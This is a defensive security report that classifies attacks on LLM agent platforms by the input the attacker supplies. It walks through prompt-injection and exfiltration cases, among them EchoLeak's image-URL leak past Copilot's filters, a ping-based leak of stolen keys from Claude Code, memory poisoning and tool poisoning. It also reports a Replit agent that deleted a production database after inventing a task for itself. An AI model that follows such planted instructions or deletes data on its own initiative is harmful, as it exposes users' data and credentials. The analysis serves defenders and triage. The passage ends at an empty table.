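# Classifying attacks on LLM agent platforms by the input the attacker supplies: prompts, third-party modules, workflows and configuration

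## Agent platforms, their parts and the parties who can fix them

An agent platform is software that hosts, builds or runs agents based on a large language model (LLM) and connects them to tools, data and credentials. The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses it for a system that pursues a goal for a user with the help of external tools, and this report does the same. The security problem comes from the connections because, while a chatbot fooled by an attacker produces bad text, a fooled agent can forward mail, delete files or run commands with somebody else's credentials.

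One way to classify attacks on these platforms is by what the attacker supplied: text the model reads, an add-on the platform loads, a workflow it executes, or a setting it applies. This is a working scheme, not a published standard. Applying it to an incoming report requires knowing the parts of a platform and who can change each one.

### Three kinds of platform

In a visual workflow builder such as Langflow, n8n or Flowise, the user draws an automation as boxes joined by lines. Langflow calls the drawing a flow and each box a component; n8n calls them a workflow and a node. n8n stores each workflow as a file in JSON, a plain-text data format. The file records the nodes, their parameters and their connections, and users freely export, share and import these files. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that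 involve an LLM. Only 23% ran in a straight line from start to finish. In the most common arrangement, the model made one judgement between two pieces of ordinary program logic.

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads and edits project files and runs shell commands in a developer's own environment. Claude Code users write permission rules in a settings file. A sample file from Anthropic allows the project's test command and blocks a common download tool and the reading of files that hold secrets. Users can also connect Claude Code to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to an agent through an open standard.

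OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, is an open-source personal agent. It runs on a machine the user controls and takes requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides it into seven parts: the user interface, a gateway that authenticates and routes messages, a runtime that plans and calls tools, the model, a system of installable skills, a memory, and "execution nodes" that reach the file system, the terminal and the browser. Text in a chat message can pass through these parts and cause the agent to run a command on the user's computer.

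### One task, followed through the platform

Suppose a small company wants an agent to read its support mailbox and file a ticket for every fault a customer reports. The n8n version would look much like a public template that Tang and colleagues describe. In that template, a workflow checks Gmail every 15 minutes, a model sorts the new messages into categories, and the workflow saves a draft reply. The company's workflow would create a ticket instead of a draft.

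The workflow engine acts first, without using a model. A trigger node fetches the new mail, and the engine passes it to the next node in the stored definition. The engine runs whatever the definition contains, including nodes that hold program code.

The next node combines the company's instruction with the subject and body of the email, exactly as the sender wrote them, and sends both to the model. The instruction is to decide whether the message reports a fault and, if so, to write a title and a summary. The model's input now includes a stranger's words. Such words can also arrive in the results that the agent's tools return and in the description of each tool, which, according to Langflow, the agent reads to judge whether the tool suits the request.

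To write the ticket, the agent needs a connector to the company's ticket system. If n8n has none built in, an administrator can install a "community node", a third-party package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The platform loads this package as a module. On Langflow the module might be an MCP server, and on OpenClaw a skill or a plugin. The connector then logs in to the ticket system with a stored credential and creates the ticket.

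Settings affect all of these steps. They control who may log in to the platform, whether outsiders can reach it over the internet, which credentials a workflow may use, and whether the workflow may run shell commands. The customer who wrote the email sees none of this, and in most companies the employee who reads the tickets doesn't either.

### Trust boundaries and sinks

A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted component. The ticket task has one at the mailbox, where text from anyone can reach a process that holds the company's credentials.

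Conventional software protects such a crossing by keeping commands and data apart. A programmer who uses a prepared statement, for example, fixes the database query in advance, and the database treats whatever a visitor types as a value, even if it looks like a command. An LLM has no equivalent because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, it receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens (the fragments of text it processes) and works on them together. A platform can put markers around the email, and a model developer can train the model to rank the company's instructions above a stranger's. Both measures help, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got past both. The paper conjectures that defences inside the model will always fail against a persistent attacker, though nobody has proved this.

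OpenClaw's *Security* guide describes how the software wraps outside content in warning markers and removes character sequences that the model could mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. It also advises operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what a manipulated model can do. Firm protection therefore has to come from a component outside the model that checks each requested action against a policy and blocks any action the policy forbids.

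Platforms also have internal trust boundaries. An OpenClaw advisory in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, concerns the boundary between the model and the human operator. OpenClaw lets the agent change some of its own settings, and before version 2026.4.23 it protected the rest with a list of forbidden changes. The developers replaced this with a short list of permitted changes and rated the flaw high severity. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable function, but under OpenClaw's rules the model acting for the owner is not trusted as the owner is.

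The sink is the operation where an attack takes effect, such as running a command, reading a file or sending data out. It can be far from the entry point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which the entry point was instructions hidden in a code file. The agent read secret keys from the developer's machine and then ran `ping`, a harmless-looking command that tests whether another computer answers. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name on the network, and this lookup was the sink because the name contained the stolen data. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before `ping`.

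Sinks also occur where developers did not expect them. GCVE's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* describes a feature in which a model writes component code and Langflow checks it. The check executed the code on the server, so anyone who could steer the model's output could run a program there.

### The four input classes

In a **prompt** attack, the attacker supplies text. In the ticket task, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the mailbox and forward them, an example the Frontier Model Forum also uses. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect here because the agent finds the text in outside content, and direct when the attacker types it to the agent.

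In a **module** attack, the attacker supplies an add-on, for example by publishing a convenient ticket connector and waiting for an administrator to install it. The attack need not involve the model. Lifeboat Foundation's *N8n Supply Chain Attack Abuses Community Nodes to Steal OAuth Tokens* reposts a news account of community nodes that stole login tokens from n8n users. In that account, the researchers Kiran Raj and Henrik Plate explain that such nodes receive decrypted keys and tokens while a workflow runs, and that no sandbox separates them from n8n.

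In a **workflow** attack, the attacker supplies the workflow definition that the engine executes. Langflow lets an owner share a flow publicly so visitors can run it without logging in. According to Vulners' *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint*, a visitor could submit their own flow with Python code in its nodes, and the server would build that flow instead of the stored one.

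A **configuration** attack works through a setting. For convenience on a laptop, Langflow has an automatic login that treats every request as coming from the superuser. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* tells deployers to switch it off and never to expose the server to the internet without proper protection. If a deployer ignores both warnings, anyone who finds the server can use it as administrator. The phrase "what the attacker supplied" fits this class less well than the other three, because the attacker may just find an unsafe setting that someone else left. In other cases the attacker does supply the setting, for example by slipping a changed permissions file into a shared code repository. The next section gives rules for doubtful cases.

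Wang and colleagues sort threats to OpenClaw by the layer they affect: the model's reasoning, tool execution, or communication with users and other agents. The Frontier Model Forum lists prompt injection, memory poisoning, and compromised tools as the key attack vectors. Neither has separate categories for attacks through workflows or configuration, which tend to be fixed in ordinary software or through administration.

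### Who can change what

Four parties matter for most reports.

| Party | In the ticket task | What the party can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform vendor | The developers of n8n | The platform's code, the defaults it ships with, the modules it lists or blocks |
| Module author | Whoever published the ticket connector | The connector's code, its description, its updates |
| Deployer | The company's administrator | The installed version and modules, credentials, permissions, network exposure |
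| End user | The support employee | The tasks and content given to the agent, and any approvals the platform asks for |

Vendors have only limited control over third-party modules. n8n inspects some community nodes and marks them as verified, and its *Blocklist* names nodes that nobody can install, including intentionally malicious ones. For everything else on npm, n8n's *Risks* warns that a community node has full access to the machine n8n runs on. A deployer who hosts n8n can switch community nodes off. Employees usually have no such choice. According to n8n's *Install verified community nodes*, only the owner and administrators install these nodes, but every member of the instance can then use them. Anthropic reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, and encourages users to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust.

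One party may have several roles. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer is both deployer and end user, and a company that writes its own connector is also a module author. The table omits the developer of the underlying model, who can make the model harder to fool but cannot fix a platform that executes a stranger's workflow. With Claude Code, the model developer and the platform vendor are the same company. People usually call such arrangements "shared responsibility", which is accurate but does not specify who must act on a given report.

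### Vulnerability, malicious artefact, misconfiguration

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product, and the usual remedy is a corrected version. Many vulnerabilities have a CVE identifier, a public label for one specific vulnerability in a specific product. For example, the Langflow flaw with public flows is CVE-2026-33017. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign the identifiers. According to the programme's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, the identifier and its record let different parties be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) separately rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

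Malicious artefacts, such as the token-stealing n8n nodes, are built to do harm. They work as their authors intended, so there is no flaw to correct, and the remedy is to remove and block them and replace any credentials exposed to them. The CVE rules reflect this. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes the 2024 text, under which general-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, while a legitimate product modified to become malicious may. A single incident can involve both a malicious artefact and a vulnerability. GitLab's advisory database records a bug in OpenClaw's skill installer that let a skill choose a folder outside its own area for its files. A skill that exploits this is a malicious artefact, but the bug is a vulnerability in the installer and remains after the skill is deleted.

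In a misconfiguration, the product works as designed but somebody has set it up unsafely. The deployer can normally fix this by changing a setting. Responsibility is less clear when the default is insecure, because the vendor ships the unsafe setting and the deployer only fails to change it. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists this as a weakness of the product under CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, which covers defaults that are not secure as shipped and that the installer or administrator is meant to change.

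Whether a report counts as a vulnerability often depends on how the vendor describes the product's purpose. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists findings that its maintainers close without action, including reports that show only a successful prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/N8n-Nodes-Base package* lists an n8n node as a security risk wherever some users are not fully trusted, even though the node's whole purpose is to run commands on the host machine.

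Vendors also change what they treat as a defect, so the same report can get a different answer a few months later. In June 2026, Langflow's *Block custom components* still said that any user on a shared server could write code and have the server execute it, and called this expected behaviour, "not a defect". According to a later edition, since version 1.13.2 only a superuser can do this by default, and upgrading applies the restriction to existing installations too.

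A report may also need two entries. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory on Langflow's code-checking feature, default settings such as automatic login may widen the exposure. The vendor has to stop the check from executing code. Until that fix is installed, the deployer can turn off automatic login and take the server off the open internet.

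## How to decide which class an attack belongs to

Reports of attacks usually begin with the damage, such as an agent sending private mail to a stranger. The attack's class depends on what the attacker supplied, and an analyst can work back from the damage to that input in five steps.

1. Name the object the attacker wrote or altered, at the size at which the platform takes it in. A platform loads a module whole, so the module is the object even if only its description is malicious. It does not load a code repository whole. A coding agent reads a repository's settings file and its written instructions separately, so each of these is an object.
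2. Name the component that first interpreted the object: the model, the module loader, the workflow engine or the settings reader. To interpret an object is to act on its content. A trigger that copies an email into the model's input only carries it.
3. Note what the victim had to do, such as install a package, open a folder, approve a command, or nothing at all. The answer doesn't change the class, but the severity score will need it.
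4. Record the weakness and the sink separately. The weakness is the check that was missing or faulty, and it may be in a different component from the operation that did the harm.
5. Classify the attack by the first object the attacker controlled, and list later ones as steps. An email that persuades an agent to install a malicious module is a prompt attack with a module step. Where an object could belong to two classes, the component named in step 2 decides.

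A variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is an easy first case. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions into a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot emails earlier messages and attachments to an outside address. The object is the email, and the model is the first component to interpret it. The victim only asks for a summary, but text inside the thread can start an action the employee never requested, which is the weakness. The sink is the outgoing email. This is a prompt attack with no further steps.

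The rule in step 5 is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. It needs two additions because some attackers supply nothing that fits the four classes.

The first addition covers unsafe settings that the attacker finds rather than supplies, such as automatic login on an exposed Langflow server. The analyst should name the setting that let the attacker in, classify the attack as configuration, and note "found" instead of "supplied" so that investigators know there may be no tampered file to look for.

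The other addition is "none" as a possible result. OpenClaw lets its operator list the people whose messages the agent accepts. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how this check worked for Nextcloud Talk, a messaging service. OpenClaw accepted a match on either the sender's permanent ID or the sender's display name, and any Nextcloud user can change their own display name. A stranger who took the name "alice" could therefore give orders to an agent whose operator trusted only Alice. The attacker supplied a false name, and an ordinary access check interpreted it. Calling this a configuration attack would blame an operator whose setting was reasonable. It is a conventional software flaw, which the developers fixed by no longer matching on names. The analyst should record "none" as the class and list the stranger's orders as a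 prompt step.

### The rival rule: classify by what has to change

Many security engineers would start from the other end and ask which component needs repair. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, have published a careful version of this rule. They studied the code that sits between the model and the machine in personal agents such as OpenClaw, and they defined five boundaries, each with a question:

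- Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions?
- Is this value safe to pass to something that executes it?
- Does this action stay inside its sandbox, its folder and its size limit?
- Is this web address, log line or error message safe to send out?
- Is this caller allowed to use this function?

An analyst goes through the questions in order and stops at the first sink whose guard is missing, and that boundary gives the category. Zhang and colleagues test the rule on an untrusted request header that ends up in a log. They put the flaw under network and communication because a programmer would repair the line that writes the log, even though the header's outside origin suggests an input problem. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, also sort by component, using four layers (perception,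 "brain", action and interaction). They argue that tying weaknesses to components gives designers a basis for securing them.

Classifying an attack by its repair is appealing because the category identifies the code to edit. However, the analyst must already know the repair, and reports often arrive before anyone does. Some attacks also have several possible repairs, which are the responsibility of different parties.

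Three doubtful cases show where the two rules agree and where they don't.

| Case | First interpreter | What the victim did | Class by what the attacker supplied | Class by what has to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool description that carries instructions | Module loader | Installed the module or connected to its server | Module | Prompt or module, depending on the repair |
| A settings file in a cloned repository | Settings reader | Opened the project in a coding agent | Configuration | Configuration |
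| An issue comment that reaches an agent in an automated pipeline | Model | Nothing, once the pipeline was running | Prompt | Workflow |

#### The tool description

An attack that hides instructions in a tool's description belongs to the module class because the attacker supplies the tool, even though the harm comes from text that the model reads. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as "tool poisoning", a category that also includes malicious code inside the tool and is separate from indirect prompt injection. Sotiropoulos likewise puts malicious tool metadata under supply-chain attacks.

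The repair rule gives no single answer, because a platform developer and a deployer would repair the same attack in different places and so classify it differently. The developer would make the repair where the software puts the description into the model's input, which is the first boundary in the list by Zhang and colleagues. The deployer would remove the module.

A fair objection to "module" here is that it puts a hostile description in the same class as hostile code, although a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss a paragraph of English. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for this kind of reason. It counts two attacks in the same artefact as distinct if one needs the model to follow text and the other needs code to run. An analyst who uses the four classes should preserve this distinction by recording that the model read the description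 after the loader had accepted the module.

If a connector is not malicious but fetches a web page or bug report in which an attacker has left instructions, this is a prompt attack, because the attacker wrote the fetched text and not the connector. Experts do not seem to agree on such cases. Kim and colleagues cite an attack that reached private GitHub repositories as indirect prompt injection, while Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list a "GitHub MCP exploit" as a supply-chain attack. These are probably the same incident. If the connector was not malicious, the supply-chain label could lead a deployer to replace software that had nothing wrong with it.

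#### The settings file

A developer clones a repository and opens it in a coding agent. The repository contains a settings file that permits commands the developer would normally have to approve. The settings reader applies the file, so the class is configuration. The repair is also in the settings reader, for example making the agent ask before it applies settings from an unfamiliar project, so both rules give the same class.

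CLAUDE.md is harder to classify. This file holds standing instructions in ordinary language, and OpenClaw loads it into the model's input before each call. Suwansathit and colleagues place it on two attack surfaces: the distribution of plugins and skills, and the model's context window. A malicious CLAUDE.md in a cloned repository is a prompt attack rather than a configuration attack, because no settings reader enforces the file. The model reads it and may or may not comply. The same text inside an installable skill would count as a module attack, because the platform takes in the skill as a unit. This boundary is somewhat artificial but useful in practice, since someone can withdraw a skill from a registry, while a text file in a repository may not be listed in one.

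#### The issue comment

Software projects often run automated jobs when something happens in their repository. In this case, a stranger starts a job by commenting on an issue (a public thread about a bug or a request). An agent in the job reads the comment while holding the project's credentials. *Comment and Control* (2026) calls this kind of attack "agentic workflow hijacking".

Despite that name, this attack belongs to the prompt class, because the model is the first component to act on what the attacker's comment says. The engine runs steps that the maintainers wrote, and the comment only starts them and is passed along as input. However, the maintainers can fix this most dependably by changing the workflow, either to limit who may start the job or to give the agent credentials that can do little harm.

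If the job had no model and pasted the comment straight into a shell command, the attack would be ordinary command injection and its class would be "none".

#### Which rule to use

Classifying an attack by the object the attacker supplied is better than classifying it by the component that needs repair. The analyst needs to know only how the attack arrived, and the class stays the same if the vendor later changes its mind about what counts as a defect, as Langflow did with custom components. The component that needs repair should go in a separate field that allows more than one entry.

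The issue comment is also evidence that an attack's class doesn't determine who must act. The maintainers who wrote the workflow are best placed to stop this attack, even though its class, prompt, might suggest that the responsibility falls to the model's developer or to nobody.

### Classification by place in the architecture

Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by attack surface, meaning the interface that contains the vulnerable operation. They then matched each surface to the stages of an attack at which an intruder could exploit it.

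| Attack surface | Advisories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container, the sandbox around tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context window | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three others together | 6 | 1.3% |

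The plugin and context-window rows, which correspond roughly to module and prompt attacks, make up about 8% of the total. The gateway and the chat services account for just over half. Many flaws there are like the false display name. Of the 35 chat-service advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined closely, 13 had that same cause, on Telegram, Discord, Matrix and other services. Developers had written each connection separately and repeated the mistake. Someone who sorted these reports only by what the attacker supplied would mark many of them "none" and could easily miss the shared cause.

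The advisory counts do not measure how often attackers use each route. In February, the rules on commands were the largest group, with 46 of 190 advisories (24.2%). By April they had 77, but their share had fallen to 16.4% because researchers had started to look elsewhere. OpenClaw also closes reports that show only a prompt injection, which lowers the context-window figure.

Academic papers cover a very different mix of attacks from vulnerability reports. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on the security of LLM agents and found that 66% dealt with the perception layer, mostly prompt injection and similar attacks on the model's input. Only 4.7% dealt with the action layer, which includes tool misuse and sandbox escape. An analyst who knows the field from its papers will probably overestimate how many incoming vulnerability reports involve prompt attacks.

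The stages can also distinguish attacks within a class. Of two prompt attacks, one might stop at a misleading answer and the other go on to steal credentials. Suwansathit and colleagues took five of their six stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods, and added "context manipulation". At this stage the attacker has changed what the model treats as true or wanted, but has not yet run any code or broken any rule. When the policy check later runs, the tool call appears normal.

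### Classification by weakness and by missing guard

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) worked from complaints instead of advisories. They matched each of 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard weakness catalogue, producing 521 matches across 59 types. Access failures were the largest group with 184 matches (35.3%), followed by exposure of sensitive data (18.4%), injection (16.7%) and unsafe execution (11.7%).

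A match in these figures means that a post or issue contained evidence of a weakness. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit it. One post can also produce several matches, as when a Reddit user described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, plain-text credentials and poor logging. The 35.3% figure is therefore not the share of attacks on OpenClaw that are access attacks.

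CWE labels are still useful beside the input class. A deployer who knows only that an attack belongs to the configuration class cannot tell whether the server lacks a login, stores its keys badly or listens on the wrong network, and each problem has a different remedy. The access group also falls under more than one of the four classes. It contains exposed gateways, which are a configuration problem, and agents that exceed the permissions their owners meant to give, which an attacker could exploit with a prompt. Some of the complaints describe real weaknesses that have no input class because no attacker is involved. For example, one user's agent went into a retry loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

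Zhang and colleagues' boundaries are more specific to agents than CWE is. Unlike the input class, they also show which guard was missing. For example, one malicious email might lead an agent to write a file outside its permitted folder, and another might lead it to fetch an internal web address. Both are prompt attacks, but a programmer would fix the first where the software opens files and the second where it makes network requests.

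Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their categories help people find flaws. They used 229 OpenClaw advisories to write search rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, and then tried the rules on 217 others. Semgrep found 66.8% of known flaws with the new rules, up from 21.7% with its standard rules, and CodeQL found 75.1%, up from 13.8%. On live code, the rules raised many false alarms that people had to sort out by hand. The categories are therefore good for auditing source code, but they leave out failures that depend on the model's judgement or on how the software is deployed, which include many prompt and configuration attacks.

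### Classification by mechanism and timing

Truong-Le and colleagues come closest to separating everything an analyst might want to know about an attack. They collected 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources and gave each a main class based on its decisive mechanism, such as prompt injection, poisoned memory or a compromised supply chain. They separately recorded the attacker's access, the delivery channel, the insertion point and the activation condition.

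The difference between insertion and activation matters most in practice. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text enters the assistant's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later. The input class is prompt, the same as for an email that takes effect at once. But deleting the original message would not end the attack, because the harmful text is now in the memory. In such a case, an analyst should also record where the text was stored and what event brought it back.

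How people divide attacks also affects which kind looks most common. In the collection of Truong-Le and colleagues, attacks on tools and MCP servers are the largest group by number of attacks, but prompt injection and action hijacking appear in more papers than any other class.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, object to classifying attacks along a single dimension. An attack may enter through a tool's output, distort the model's reasoning, stay in memory and later cause an unauthorised action, and one label would omit most of that path. They instead label the affected part, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the type of agent on which researchers tested the attack, allowing several labels for each. This is a good objection to using the input class alone. But their labels do not record the order of events, which an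 analyst investigating an incident usually needs. The ordered list of steps in the procedure above records it with little extra work.

### The OWASP Top 10

The list of risks an analyst is most likely to see in a report is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Its ten risks are numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped develop the list.

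The entries describe different stages of an attack. ASI04, supply-chain vulnerabilities, describes how something harmful got in. ASI05, unexpected code execution, describes what happened afterwards, and ASI08, cascading failures, describes how the damage spread. Attacks from one input class can therefore fall under several entries. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak under ASI01 (goal hijacking), an attack on the agent Auto-GPT under ASI05, and the attack on Gemini's memory under ASI06 (memory poisoning). All three begin with text that an attacker wrote for a model to read. In the Auto-GPT case, the text was instructions on a web page to download and run a script.

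OWASP's entries are most useful for incidents that the four classes don't cover. ASI09 covers people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it confidently. ASI10, rogue agents, includes an incident at the coding company Replit in which an agent deleted a production database after inventing a maintenance task for itself. Nobody had attacked the agent, so an analyst following the procedure would find no attacker-supplied object and would have to treat the report as a malfunction.

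A reference to "the OWASP category" can also be ambiguous. The OWASP Top 10 has a separate entry for the tool supply chain, but OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer threat catalogue that accompanies the Top 10, does not list the supply chain as a new threat because an older OWASP list for LLM applications already covers it. Analysts should therefore record the list and its year along with the number.

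### Origin of the four classes, and agreement between analysts

No known publication classifies attacks by the four categories of prompt, module, workflow and configuration. The closest is a list in *Agents of Chaos* of what can carry malicious content into an agent system. It includes prompts, skills, workflows, MCP servers, configurations, model components and software dependencies, but Truong-Le and colleagues do not use it to classify attacks. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) has four other categories: input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and protocol vulnerabilities.

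No one has published a measure of how consistently people apply the four classes, but there are some figures for related schemes. Researchers usually report the percentage of items on which two people agreed and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the review by Hossain and colleagues, a second person independently classified 15 of the 85 papers and agreed with the first on 94% of the vulnerability labels, with a kappa of 0.88. Akhond and colleagues report 96.6% agreement over 885 items, with kappa between 0.875 and 0.920.

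Both results are high, but neither is easy to apply to a security team's work. Fifteen papers is a small sample, and a research paper normally explains its attack more clearly than a bug report does. Of the 885 items in the study by Akhond and colleagues, 543 are suggestions for protection, and the agreement also covered decisions about whether to keep an item.

Before relying on the four classes, a team could test them itself by having two people independently classify the same past reports. They should compare their answers to the first two steps as well as the final class. If both named the same object and the same first interpreter but chose different classes, the rule needs clearer wording. If they named different objects, the report probably lacks a fact that somebody should ask for.

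## Attacks through prompts

A prompt attack causes harm when a model turns an attacker's words into a tool call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences, and describes the cycle that agents typically repeat. The agent starts with a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user, and may also look up related documents. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and its parameters, and the platform executes it. The result goes into the model's context (all the text it is currently working from), and the cycle starts again.

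A direct injection enters at the start of this cycle as the request, while an indirect injection enters later through a tool result or a document search.

An indirect attack could target the support mailbox from the first section if the agent there can also search and send mail. A stranger's email reports a fault and adds a request to find recent invoices and forward them. The mail tool fetches the message and places it in the model's context alongside the company's instructions. When the model writes its next tool call, it may follow the stranger's request and search for invoices. The platform checks that the agent is allowed to search the mailbox, then runs the search with the company's credentials. The invoices enter the context, and the next tool call, which the agent also has permission to make, sends them out.

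| Channel | What the attacker writes | Why the model reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | A product review, a comment or the page itself | The agent opens the page during a task |
| Email | A message to somebody in the organisation | The agent fetches new mail or searches old mail |
| Document | A file that people share or upload | The agent looks for material on the user's question |
| Tool output | A record or an issue comment that a tool returns | The agent calls the tool for another purpose |
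| Memory | Text that the agent saved in an earlier session | The agent recalls it, possibly weeks later |

Tool descriptions can carry instructions too, but those attacks belong to the module class. Pictures are a less obvious channel. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose between three packs of a soft drink. Adding false promotional claims to the photograph of the least popular pack, and changing nothing else, raised the rate at which the agent chose it from 10% to 77%. This is still a prompt attack because the model is the first component to interpret the picture.

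### Whether the attacker is the user

For triage, whose agent the text reached matters more than whether it arrived directly or indirectly. A user who gets their own agent to break a rule usually gains only what their account could already access, but a stranger who steers someone else's agent gains that person's access, which crosses a trust boundary between people.

In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025), the attacker is always the user. The study tests custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a builder supplies with instructions, files and tools and publishes in OpenAI's store. The researchers tried to make top-ranked GPTs misuse a tool, for example to draw a violent scene or to list the top-level folders of the machine that runs the GPT's code. They tried each attack three times and counted it as a success if it worked at least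 once.

A plain request in the chat worked on 40.5% of the targets. When the researchers put the same request in another application that ChatGPT could read and told the GPT to follow it, the attack worked on 92.2%. Putting the request in an uploaded file worked on 95.4%.

The two higher figures do not measure the risk from a hostile web page. In these tests, the person who planted the instruction also told the GPT to follow it, so nobody else's agent was under attack. The results do suggest that the GPTs applied their rules less strictly to text from files and applications than to text in the chat, which is how Wu and colleagues interpret them.

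Users who attack the agent they are using can still harm someone else, such as the agent's builder. A single basic request extracted the builder's hidden instructions from 80.2% of the GPTs tested, and requests for details of 40 custom tools and 24 knowledge files succeeded every time. A builder may have expected all of this to stay private. An analyst should check whether the platform was holding anything for another person before closing a report because the user attacked their own agent.

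### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and described it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

The attacker sent one email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts let it through. The email was long and repeated the instructions under headings on ordinary office topics such as onboarding and leave. Copilot looks for material related to an employee's question, so this layout made it more likely that some part of the email would match.

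The email had no effect until an employee asked Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot then retrieved the email together with internal material. Following the email's instruction, Copilot wrote the most sensitive information in its context into a web address, and it gave that address as the source of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the request sent the data outside the organization.

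Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in an alternative notation. The Copilot page also restricted the sites from which the browser could load images, but one permitted site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's server. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and the documents it had fetched. The sink in the discoverers' version was this image request, rather than the outgoing email used in the variant described earlier.

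People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to click anything. The attack still required the victim to use Copilot, according to the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

Microsoft's own description, in the CVE record that GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, is a single sentence about "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record also marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, meaning it runs only on the vendor's servers. Microsoft deployed the fix there in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published the CVE on 11 June. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Ravia adds that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented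 the attack. His article also promotes Aim Labs' own protective product, but his claim is consistent with Microsoft having made the fix entirely on its side.

The record does not show which of the failed safeguards Microsoft repaired. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes. Copilot began stripping the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some situations. Both changes limit the paths available to an attacker, but neither alters how the model treats hostile text that still reaches it.

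The weakness labels don't help an analyst find similar cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record from August 2025, lists command injection, and the current record lists a broader injection category. Neither label distinguishes an email that a model reads from a string that a program passes to a shell. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory on a later Copilot flaw, includes a similar sentence about command injection and a notice that Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem. A deployer can't tell from that description which class of input the attacker supplied, and has no action to take.

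### Measured success rates

*Who Pays the Price?* contains one of the more realistic measurements of indirect injection. Its test set, StakeBench, uses a working online shop where an agent buys things for a user. In the indirect attacks, the attacker can write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details. StakeBench combines 22 attack templates with 12 product categories to make 264 cases. Each case was run three times on four combinations of agent and model, for a total of 3,168 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took an action that achieved the attacker's aim.

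| Agent and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that disrupted the user's task | Direct attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
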